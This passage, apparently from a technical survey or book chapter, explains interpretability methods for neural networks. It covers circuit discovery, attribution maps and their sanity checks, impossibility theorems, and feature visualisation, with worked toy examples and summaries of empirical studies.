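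Results on trained language models are much less tidy. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 using different kinds of sentence, then tested each circuit on the other kinds. With one gradient-based method, the circuit found on ordinary sentences with two people had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those same sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored higher on the ordinary sentences, at 0.33. The low scores on the sentences used for the search suggest that it had not found a good circuit for the task at all, so the poor transfer is weak evidence about circuits that people derive by hand. The results do show that a search can return a circuit that explains little.

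People still have to choose the behaviour, prompts, ablation, measure of success and threshold. Choices like these led Mahale's analyses to such different circuits. People must also work out what the components do. ACDC might return the connections between GPT-2's heads, but it would not show that one head copies names and another rules out the repeated name. Attribution graphs can start from units that already have descriptions, but someone still has to judge whether those descriptions are right and whether the connected units form an algorithm.

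## Attribution maps: which parts of an input mattered

Finding a circuit takes a lot of work, even when the search is automated. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, takes far less, and some versions need only a single backward pass through the network. Users usually see it as a heatmap over a photograph or as highlighted words in a text. *Explainable Deep Learning* distinguishes between methods that send a signal from the output back to the input and methods that alter the input and compare the outputs.

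### Sending a signal back from the output

The simplest map is the gradient. If *F*(*x*) is the network's score for a class and *x*ⱼ is the value of one pixel, that pixel's score on the map is

∂*F*/∂*x*ⱼ

A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by *x*ⱼ. In a linear network, setting the pixel to zero lowers the class score by exactly this product.

A gradient can be zero even for a pixel that matters. Suppose the class score rises with a pixel's brightness until the pixel is half lit, then stays at 1. The gradient for a fully lit pixel is 0, although switching the pixel off would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, by Sundararajan and colleagues (2017), addresses this by comparing the input with a baseline *x̄*, often a black image. It averages the gradients along the straight line between the two:

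IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x̄*ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x̄* + *t*(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x*ⱼ d*t*

In the example, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the pixel gets a score of 1. The pixels' scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x̄*), a property called completeness. The map shows how the difference in output between this input and the baseline divides among the pixels. Any pixel that equals the baseline scores 0, so a zebra's black stripes always score 0 with a black baseline.

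Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues (2017), shows which regions of an image contain activity that tends to raise the class score. It uses the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, where each filter *k* has an activation *A*ₖ(*p*) at every position *p* on a coarse grid. The method averages the gradient over the *Z* positions to get a weight for each filter, then adds up the weighted activations:

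αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σₚ ∂*F*/∂*A*ₖ(*p*)

map(*p*) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ(*p*))

Layer-wise relevance propagation, by Bach and colleagues (2015), starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. A neuron *k* with relevance *R*ₖ shares it among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

*R*ᵢ = Σₖ (*x*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ / Σₗ *x*ₗ*w*ₗₖ) *R*ₖ

Here *x*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i*, *w*ᵢₖ is its weight into neuron *k*, and the sum over *l* covers all of that neuron's inputs. The result shows how the output divides among the contributions that neurons pass on. Researchers have developed many variants, partly because the denominator can be close to zero. One variant counts only the positive contributions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that one form of relevance propagation gives the same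 map as gradient × input in ReLU networks without biases.

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but replaces negative values with zero whenever the backward pass reaches a ReLU neuron. Its maps are sharper and more attractive than plain gradient maps, but they no longer show how fast the score changes.

### Altering the input

Perturbation methods need only the network's outputs. Occlusion, the simplest, covers one region at a time and records how far the score falls. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), fits a linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input, picking the coefficients *v* that minimise

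Σᵢ πᵢ [*F*(*x*ᵢ) − *v*₀ − *v*·*z*ᵢ]² + a penalty on *v*

where *x*ᵢ is an altered copy, *z*ᵢ lists which parts of the original it keeps, and πᵢ gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. To apply them to an input, one starts from a baseline, adds the parts one at a time and notes how much each raises the score. A part's Shapley value is its average increase over all possible orders:

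φⱼ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*u*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *u*(*S*)]

There are *d* parts, *S* runs over every set of parts that leaves out *j*, and *u*(*S*) is the average score when the parts in *S* keep their values and the rest take baseline values. Twenty parts have more than a million subsets, so SHAP, a widely used method (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), estimates the Shapley values from a sample of subsets.

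### The maps for a picture with stripes and grass

The table below shows these methods applied to the input (1, 1), a picture with both stripes and grass, for which the small network's zebra score is 2. Methods that need a baseline use the empty picture.

| Method | Question it answers | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient** | How fast does the score change with this part? | 2 | 0 |
| **Integrated gradients** | How much of the difference from the baseline comes from this part? | 2 | 0 |
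| **Relevance propagation, positive contributions only** | How much of the score passes back to this part? | 1 | 1 |
| **LIME, without a penalty** | What is this part's coefficient in the best linear imitation? | 2 | 0 |
| **Shapley values** | How much does adding this part raise the score on average? | 2 | 0 |

The Shapley values are 2 for stripes and 0 for grass, because adding stripes raises the score by 2 whether or not grass is already there, and adding grass never changes it. Grad-CAM is not in the table because it scores positions. If the two neurons were filters with a single position, its map would have one value, 2, for stripes and grass together.

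Relevance propagation with positive contributions assigns half the score to grass, although removing the grass doesn't change the score. Neuron *a* is 2 and neuron *b* is 0, so *a* receives the whole score. Stripes and grass each contributed 1 to *a*, so each gets 1. The method misses the cancelling effect of grass because that effect runs through *b*, which has no relevance to pass on.

The plain rule would divide zero by zero at neuron *b*, but it works if the stripes are slightly stronger, say 1.1. It then gives 2.2 to stripes and 0 to grass, which matches gradient × input. The positive rule gives 1.2 to stripes and 1.0 to grass. So whether grass appears to matter depends on the choice of rule, which a user of the finished heatmap may never see.

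### Randomising the network

Nobody can check a map of a large network against the full truth in this way. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more modest check, which is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether its maps change. In Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, they replaced the weights with random values block by block, from the output to the input. At each step they compared the new maps with the originals, measuring how similar the images looked and how well the pixels' ranks correlated. They repeated the test on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and clothing.

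The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation's maps hardly did, even after every weight was random. For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the rank correlation of the signed scores with the originals fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Without the signs, the maps still resembled the originals, and one still showed the outline of a bird. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input's values, so the image stays visible in the map whatever the gradient is.

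In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95 per cent of them, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. Integrated gradients still traced the shape of the digit, even though the networks trained on shuffled labels had learned nothing general about digits. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced images similar to some of the maps.

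Changing one weight in the small network shows why this insensitivity matters. If neuron *b* is subtracted from the output instead of added, the score becomes *a* − *b* = 2*g* and depends only on grass. For the picture with stripes and grass, the gradient changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Relevance propagation with positive contributions gives (1, 1) both times, so you cannot tell from its map which network is in use.

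*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) applied the weight test to eight methods. All the methods that leave the gradients unmodified during the backward pass were sensitive to the random weights.

### Disputes over the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task can make a good method fail a sanity check. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map of the trained network highlights it, and a map of a random network may too. The two maps then look alike even if the method depends on the network's weights.

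They therefore built tasks where they knew which part of the input a trained network should use. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a fixed group of five categories. The network reached about 77 per cent accuracy. In their examples, guided backpropagation, like the plain gradient, highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random network. So guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. But people judge these example maps by eye, and a method that passes on a specially built task may still mislead on ordinary photographs.

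Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures change. A method that returned random noise would score almost perfectly, because two noisy maps are not similar. Gradients in ReLU networks look much like noise, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

They also point out that part of a map should survive randomisation. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the lower layers, randomising the layers above cannot make the network's output depend on it, so a faithful map scores it zero before and after. When they randomised the layers above the twelfth in the classifier VGG-16, the surface of a lake and patches of grass stayed irrelevant in the relevance-propagation maps. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections copy activations past each layer, the output scores for the 1,000 categories stayed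 clearly correlated with the originals after they randomised a layer. A faithful map should change little when the network has changed so little.

These objections limit what the test can show, but it is still useful. A change in the map is weak evidence for a method, because a map of random noise would change too. An unchanged map counts against a method only if the correct map would have changed, as it would for the small network after the sign change.

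Binder and colleagues also ran a different test, in which they replaced the highest-scoring regions with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output. They found that guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Two reasonable tests thus ranked the same methods in nearly opposite orders, and the result of the second depends on what replaces the highest-scoring regions.

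### What replaces a deleted pixel

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of replacement affects deletion scores, which here measure how quickly the output falls as the highest-scoring pixels are replaced. They tested over 15 attribution methods on the classifier ResNet50, using more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 replacements, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that someone could choose a replacement to favour a particular method.

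They also proved that the problem arises in linear models. If the test sets deleted pixels to zero, the best possible maps come from gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which uses random masks. If it adds random noise to the pixels instead, the best come from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. For example, suppose the score is 3*p* + *q*, where *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 1. Setting *p* to zero lowers the score by 0.6 and setting *q* to zero lowers it by 1, so *q* seems more important. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the score by an average of 1.5 for *p* and 0.5 for *q*, so *p* seems more important. Each test therefore favors the attribution methods that measure the same effect it does.

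Insertion tests instead start from a blank image and restore the highest-scoring pixels first. Their rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images very unlike the network's usual inputs. The stability may therefore reflect how the network handles such images.

Replacing a deleted region with natural-looking content can make a correct map look wrong. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and the map highlights the snow. A generative model asked to fill in the deleted region would probably paint more snow, so the classifier's output would barely fall. Existing replacements that removed more information also produced stranger images. Picard and colleagues obtained a better compromise by synthesising, for each network, an image that leaves its second-to-last layer close to zero. An image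 that contains no information for one network may therefore contain some for another.

### Retraining after removal

According to Picard and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues (2019) argued that when a network performs worse on altered images, nobody can tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliar input. To separate the two, Hooker's team used a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They deleted the highest-scoring pixels from both the training and the test images, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Because the new network has seen black or grey patches in training, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Many popular methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than deleting pixels at random, but some methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image did better.

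Training a new network without the highlighted pixels is a fair way to find out which pixels carry information about the label, but it doesn't establish which ones the original network used. Suppose the original network used stripes, and stripes and grass always occur together. A new network trained without stripes can learn to use grass and lose no accuracy, so a map that correctly highlights stripes would fail the test.

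### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans and colleagues tested the methods by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the biases of the network's first layer so that its outputs stayed the same. This change should not affect the attributions. Barez and colleagues cite this work as evidence that some attribution methods respond to changes that have no effect on the model.

Adding 1 to both inputs and subtracting 2 from neuron *a* does the same to the small network. Neuron *b* needs no correction because the two shifts cancel. The empty picture is now (1, 1), and its zebra score is still 0. The gradient is still (2, 0), but gradient × input now gives stripes a score of 2 in a picture that has none. Integrated gradients does the same if its baseline stays at (0, 0).

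Moving the baseline along with the inputs fixes integrated gradients in this case, so the failure comes partly from misusing the method. But choosing a baseline requires knowing which value means "absent", which is easy for stripes in the small network and much harder for a pixel in a photograph.

### When attribution methods disagree

Different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, as Barez and colleagues also warn. Some of this disagreement comes from errors, but exact methods can disagree too. Suppose a score equals *s* × *g*², with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. Shapley values give 1/2 to each input, while integrated gradients gives 1/3 to *s* and 2/3 to *g*. Both results are exact and add up to the full score, but the methods use different rules to divide an effect that the inputs produce together.

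Two different networks can also get the same map. Suppose one network gives a score of 2 only to pictures with both stripes and grass, and another gives 2 to pictures with either. For a picture with both, the Shapley values are (1, 1) in each case. Removing the grass lowers the first network's score to 0 but leaves the second's at 2, so a reader can't tell from the map what removing it would do.

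### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of ambiguity affects every method that is both complete, as defined above, and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

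The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition when the local behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

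Under these assumptions, take any two ways the model might behave near the input, such as rising or falling with income. For any test that tries to tell them apart from the attribution alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of correctly detecting the second. Random guessing reaches the bound on these two probabilities, so no test based on the attribution has a better worst-case guarantee than guessing.

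The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a single input feature, where completeness forces the attribution to equal the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Suppose two loan-approval models both give a score of 0 at the baseline income of 0 and a score of 1 at the applicant's income. The first model's score rises steadily with income. The second model's score rises to 2 halfway and is falling at the applicant's income. Income gets an attribution of 1 in both models, but earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score under the first and lower it under the second.

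The guarantee concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that attributions often fail in less extreme cases too. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at the input at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing one input by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

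The image result is less damaging than it sounds because it treated each pixel as a separate input, and few people use a heatmap to predict what a slight change to one pixel would do. But the theorem extends to groups of inputs, and people have drawn the kind of conclusion it rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

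The paper's alternative is to define the question and query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and someone wants to know whether changing an input by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. Testing random values in that range never detects an effect that isn't there, and for one input the paper's formula gives a 92 per cent chance of detecting a real effect after five queries. For ten inputs that vary together, the same reliability takes roughly 20,000 queries. The method therefore works well for narrow questions, but the number of queries grows quickly as the question broadens.

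### From "highlights the object" to "uses the object"

People often look at a heatmap over a zebra and conclude that the network uses the zebra to decide. That inference requires four things to be true:

1. The highest scores fall on the zebra.
2. They fall there because of what the network learned.
3. Changing the highlighted pixels would change the output.
4. It would do so because those pixels show a zebra.

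An easy way to check whether the scores fall on the zebra is to add up those inside its outline. This is more reliable than glancing at the heatmap, because people readily recognise an animal from a few edges.

An attribution map may highlight an object because of the input's pixel values, regardless of what the network has learned. A handwritten digit usually has a black background, where every pixel is 0, so gradient × input can highlight only the digit. Comparing the map with one from a random network can help detect this problem, within the limits that Binder and colleagues describe.

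A high score also doesn't guarantee an effect on the output. In the small network, relevance propagation gives grass a score of 1, even though removing the grass doesn't change the output. The direct test is to alter the highlighted region in several ways and check the output each time, because a single replacement may itself cause a change in the output.

Even if a highlighted region matters, the map doesn't show which of its properties the network responds to. Comparing the network's outputs on altered versions of the image can show this, for example by removing the stripes but keeping the outline.

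All four may hold for one photograph but not for another. Yona and Greenfeld constructed the labels for their paired photographs so that one could soundly infer from the map which photograph was relevant.

### The defence of the gradient

A defender of gradients can reply, in line with Søgaard's argument, that a gradient is an exact fact about the network at one input and that any error lies in what readers infer from it. Bilodeau and colleagues support this by proving that, for a small enough change to one input, a gradient-based test perfectly distinguishes models that respond to the change from models that don't. SHAP and integrated gradients have no such guarantee.

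The defence is correct, but it covers less than users want. Depending on the network, a "small enough" change may be far smaller than removing an object, or even than a visible change in brightness. The defence also applies only to methods that compute a well-defined property of the network. Shapley values qualify because they are exact averages over a stated set of comparisons. Guided backpropagation is harder to defend this way because it discards negative values, so its result is no longer the rate at which anything in the network changes.

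### Attribution in transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. A deletion test can therefore leave out a patch's token instead of painting over the patch, which should make the test cleaner. Picard and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues that finds the removal problem slightly better posed for these models. When Picard and colleagues tested a vision transformer themselves, they used ordinary replacements instead of leaving out tokens, and the ranking of attribution methods under deletion changed with the replacement, as it did for ResNet50.

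Another approach is to build the map into the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a transformer that scores each image patch itself, and tests it by randomising its layers one after another. The maps before and after had a low rank correlation, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The result rules out a map that depends only on the image, but it is weaker evidence that the map is correct, since random noise would also pass the test.

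Researchers also apply attribution methods to activations inside language models, where these methods can trace information from layer to layer. Barez and colleagues consider input attribution useful for debugging, initial audits and deciding what to investigate next, but insufficient on its own when safety depends on knowing how a model computes its answer.

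## Feature visualisation and top-activating examples

An attribution map explains a single output, so finding out what a neuron has learned to detect would require comparing maps for many inputs. Feature visualisation instead produces an input that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible, and a person infers from it what the unit responds to in general. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert that popularised the method, applies it to InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. The article describes feature visualisation and attribution as the two main threads of research on interpreting networks. According to Google Research's announcement of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), the network appears to detect edges first, then textures, then patterns and finally parts of objects.

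### Optimising the input

Feature visualisation relies on activation maximisation, which leaves the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of the input instead, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains. It searches for the input *x* that maximises

*u*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

where *u*(*x*) is the unit's activation, *R*(*x*) is a penalty on unwanted images and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a filter in an image classifier, *u*(*x*) is usually the average activation over all positions. The search starts from random noise, computes the gradient with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the total, and repeats. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran at least 2,500 of these steps for each visualisation.

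Without a penalty or other restriction, the result usually looks like noise, even though it activates the unit strongly. Such patterns are related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use the same optimisation to create adversarial examples. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, lists several ways to get clearer pictures. Researchers can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the image between steps so that only robust patterns survive. They can also generate the image with a second model trained on natural images.

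These restrictions partly determine what people see. Suppose a researcher visualises the small network's neuron *b*, which computes *s* − *g*, and subtracts 2 from the score of any picture with only stripes or only grass, because such pictures are rare in the collection. A picture with only stripes then scores 1 − 2 = −1. The empty picture and the picture with both stripes and grass score 0, so the search returns one of those, although neither activates the neuron. The visualisation looks natural because of the penalty, but it reveals almost nothing about *b*.

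Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the standard feature visualisation method did not give coherent images for vision transformers. A method by Ghiasi and colleagues did, but one of its steps adds large-scale noise, which makes it close to a random search for images that excite the unit. With less noise, the images became unintelligible again. Zimmermann's team therefore left synthetic images for transformers out of their experiments.

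A further term rewards differences between the images in a batch, so that they can show more than one of a polysemantic unit's concepts. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best weight for this term could differ even between two units in the same layer. They raised the weight as far as they could while the synthetic images still excited the unit at least as much as any natural image did. This rule is a sensible way to treat different networks equally, but it can exclude informative images. Neuron *a* responds most to stripes on grass, so its visualisation under this rule could never show stripes or grass separately.

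### Top-activating examples

A simpler alternative is to run the network on a dataset, rank the inputs by the unit's activation and show the highest-ranked ones. This requires no gradients or penalties, and the results are always real photographs or sentences.

Natural examples are limited because they contain much besides what activates the unit. The top-activating examples for a unit that detects feathers will probably be photographs of birds, which also show beaks, claws and sky. A synthetic image could in principle contain only feathers, which is the main argument for making one.

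In the small network, both methods give the same answer, provided the dataset contains all four kinds of picture. The input that most excites neuron *a* is (1, 1), a picture with stripes and grass. The neuron also responds to either one alone at half the strength, but anyone who sees only this picture would naturally call it a detector of "stripes on grass". The best input for neuron *b* is (1, 0), stripes without grass. This suggests a plain stripe detector, because the picture doesn't show that grass lowers the neuron's activation from 1 to 0 when stripes are present. Both pictures do maximise activation, but they lead to wrong descriptions of the neurons.

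### Whether people can predict a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much such images help people. They used the same task that Colin and colleagues later used with CRAFT. For each filter in InceptionV1, participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images and chose between two new photographs. The explanatory images were either synthetic, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or natural examples, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline.

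The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with natural ones. They were also more confident with natural images and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. Filters that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones, which partly eases the suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative.

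Natural examples may have had an unfair advantage, because the test photographs were also natural and participants could match images by subject. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. That justifies testing on natural photographs but doesn't rule out such matching.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore used a task that requires more specific knowledge. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. If synthetic images isolate the cause of a unit's activity, they should help people choose.

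| Experiment | No examples, % correct | Synthetic, % correct | Natural, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | Near 50 | 82 | 92 |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak images | Not tested | 72 | 91 |
| Second experiment, one strong image | Not tested | 64 | 73 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), covered patches | 60 | 67 | 66–67 |

Synthetic images helped a little in the patch task, but no more than natural ones. Combining the two kinds didn't help further, and neither did blurring everything except the most important part of each natural example. Some simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well. For example, always choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible was right 63 per cent of the time. The researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't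 explain the low scores. However, the patches had a fixed size and shape, so they may often have covered only part of the decisive feature.

The 2023 study extended the first task to nine image classifiers and 767 units. It collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. With natural examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. Synthetic images were less helpful in every network where they were tested. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to understand. Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its synthetic images more helpful, which fits the idea that meaningless patterns are part of the problem.

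These scores came from test photographs at the extremes of a unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with photographs from the 99th percentile of activation, which is high but below the extreme. Accuracy fell sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic images. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so the harder photographs were probably not a different kind of case. People had learned to recognise the extreme examples without learning much about the unit's usual behaviour.

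### Making a visualisation show something else

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can be entirely unrelated to what a unit does on natural images. They built a small circuit around two existing units, one that responds to feathers (*F*) and one that responds to doughnuts (*D*). They also trained a classifier *E* that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images that appear during the optimisation. The circuit can be written as

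*B* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*)

*C* = ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

*A* = *B* + *C*

where *k* is a very large number. For a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is zero and the new unit *A* responds to feathers. During feature visualisation *E* is 0, so *C* is zero, the gradient passes only through *D*, and the search produces a doughnut.

The researchers used circuits like this to rearrange the visualisations of InceptionV1's whole last layer and even to make units display the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Their second technique needed no classifier. Synthetic images usually excite units far more than photographs do, so the researchers added units that stay inactive until activations reach that higher level. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, with no loss of accuracy.

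A company could in theory use such tricks to mislead an auditor, but they require access to the network, and there is no reason to suspect them in an ordinary one. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. In every layer, they compared the activations from each category's visualisation with those from photographs of that category. On their similarity scale, 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different categories. The similarity was around 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

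Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence supports this for the method and network they tested. Their standard may be slightly too strict, because photographs of the same category often share backgrounds as well as objects, and a good visualisation of a cat could leave the background out. But a missing background can't easily explain a similarity near zero in layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

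### What the extremes of a function reveal

In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on how well feature visualisation can predict a unit's activation. A perfect visualisation shows where the activation is highest and lowest, and what those two values are. Someone who knows only this can guess the midpoint for any new input and be wrong by at most half the unit's range. They show that for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the visualisation guarantees a smaller error. For any unit, there is another with exactly the same extremes for which the method's prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

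Stronger assumptions help surprisingly little. There is still no guarantee if the unit's activation always rises with its inputs, or if it is just a weighted sum of two or more inputs plus a constant. Neurons *a* and *b* both belong to the last group. Halve neuron *a*, so that its values run from 0 to 1, and compare it with a hypothetical neuron:

0.5*s* + 0.5*g*

0.9*s* + 0.1*g*

Both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0). But for a picture with only stripes, the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.9. Even an accurate picture of the extremes cannot distinguish the two. The guarantee exists only in very simple cases, such as a weighted function of a single input.

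Like the impossibility theorem for attribution, this result concerns the worst case. Real units may be easier, and participants in the experiments did better than chance. The theorem also considers only one highest-activating and one lowest-activating input, while researchers usually show several of each. But it does show that a better optimiser cannot fix the problem, because even the true maximum does not contain the missing information.

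### Neurons whose meaning depends on the dataset

Natural examples can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described historical events, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear and convincing meaning for the neuron.

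To see how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences from four datasets, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. This result is less surprising because these "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's output vector, not neurons inside an MLP block. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

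Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the arrangement of sentences in BERT's activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the most extreme ones in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different cluster in each dataset. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns. The strictest annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and the most generous found 1.6.

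### Remedies and what they cost

Showing examples from the whole range of activation would correct the description of neuron *a*, because pictures with only stripes or only grass would appear around the middle of the range. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024) computed separate explanations for different activation ranges in a real classifier. One neuron recognised windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation, so the top examples alone would have shown only one of the three.

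Bolukbasi and colleagues also used the whole range of activations. They divided each dataset's sentences into fifths by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each fifth. Within one dataset, the count rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9 per cent of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some of BERT's directions do have a consistent meaning. However, using the whole range gives people much more to examine, and inputs in the middle are harder to summarise than those at the top.

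Counterexamples take less work. The input that most suppresses neuron *b* is grass without stripes, and showing it next to the best input makes clear that grass suppresses the neuron, which the best input alone does not show. Borowski and colleagues found that adding images with very low activations tended to improve people's predictions, especially with natural images. But the lowest input for neuron *a* is the empty picture, which is consistent with the mistaken description "stripes on grass". A near miss, such as stripes on sand, would be a useful counterexample, but a researcher has to suspect the mistake before looking for one.

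Editing the input tests such a suspicion directly. Removing the grass from a picture of stripes on grass lowers *a* from 2 to 1 and raises *b* from 0 to 1. Editing a photograph can create an unnatural image, as in deletion tests for attribution maps. These edits also show what drives the unit but not how the unit affects the output.

Checking descriptions with people is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that evaluating all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, a small network, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods. They caution that even adding natural examples may not be enough, because others have shown that a network can be manipulated to change those too.

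### Work since 2025

Newer methods are mostly designed to produce clearer images for more kinds of network. Zhu and Cangelosi apply one framework to intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers. *VITAL* (2025) reports that most earlier methods fill an image with repeated patterns and produce images that are hard to understand on newer architectures, while its own images usually show a recognisable object. It also reports that every method, including its own, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements. Recognisable images are more plausible, but the closer a method keeps its images to real ones, the harder it is to know which details came from the unit. Comparing activations, as Geirhos and colleagues proposed, would be a better test than judging appearance.

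For language models, researchers rely mainly on top-activating examples. Text consists of separate tokens, so an optimiser cannot adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel's brightness, and keep the text readable. Barez and colleagues place feature visualisation early in the history of mechanistic interpretability, before the field turned to circuits in language models and then to sparse autoencoders, which by mid-2024 worked on models with billions of parameters. People and automated systems still commonly interpret the newer units from the text that activates them most, so the problem with neuron 221 may recur.

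Barez and colleagues also report recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims. "This unit detects questions about songs" is falsifiable only if it predicts that the unit will be active on such questions in other datasets and inactive on sentences about battles. Testing that prediction requires sentences other than the ten that suggested the description.

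## Methods that belong to more than one family

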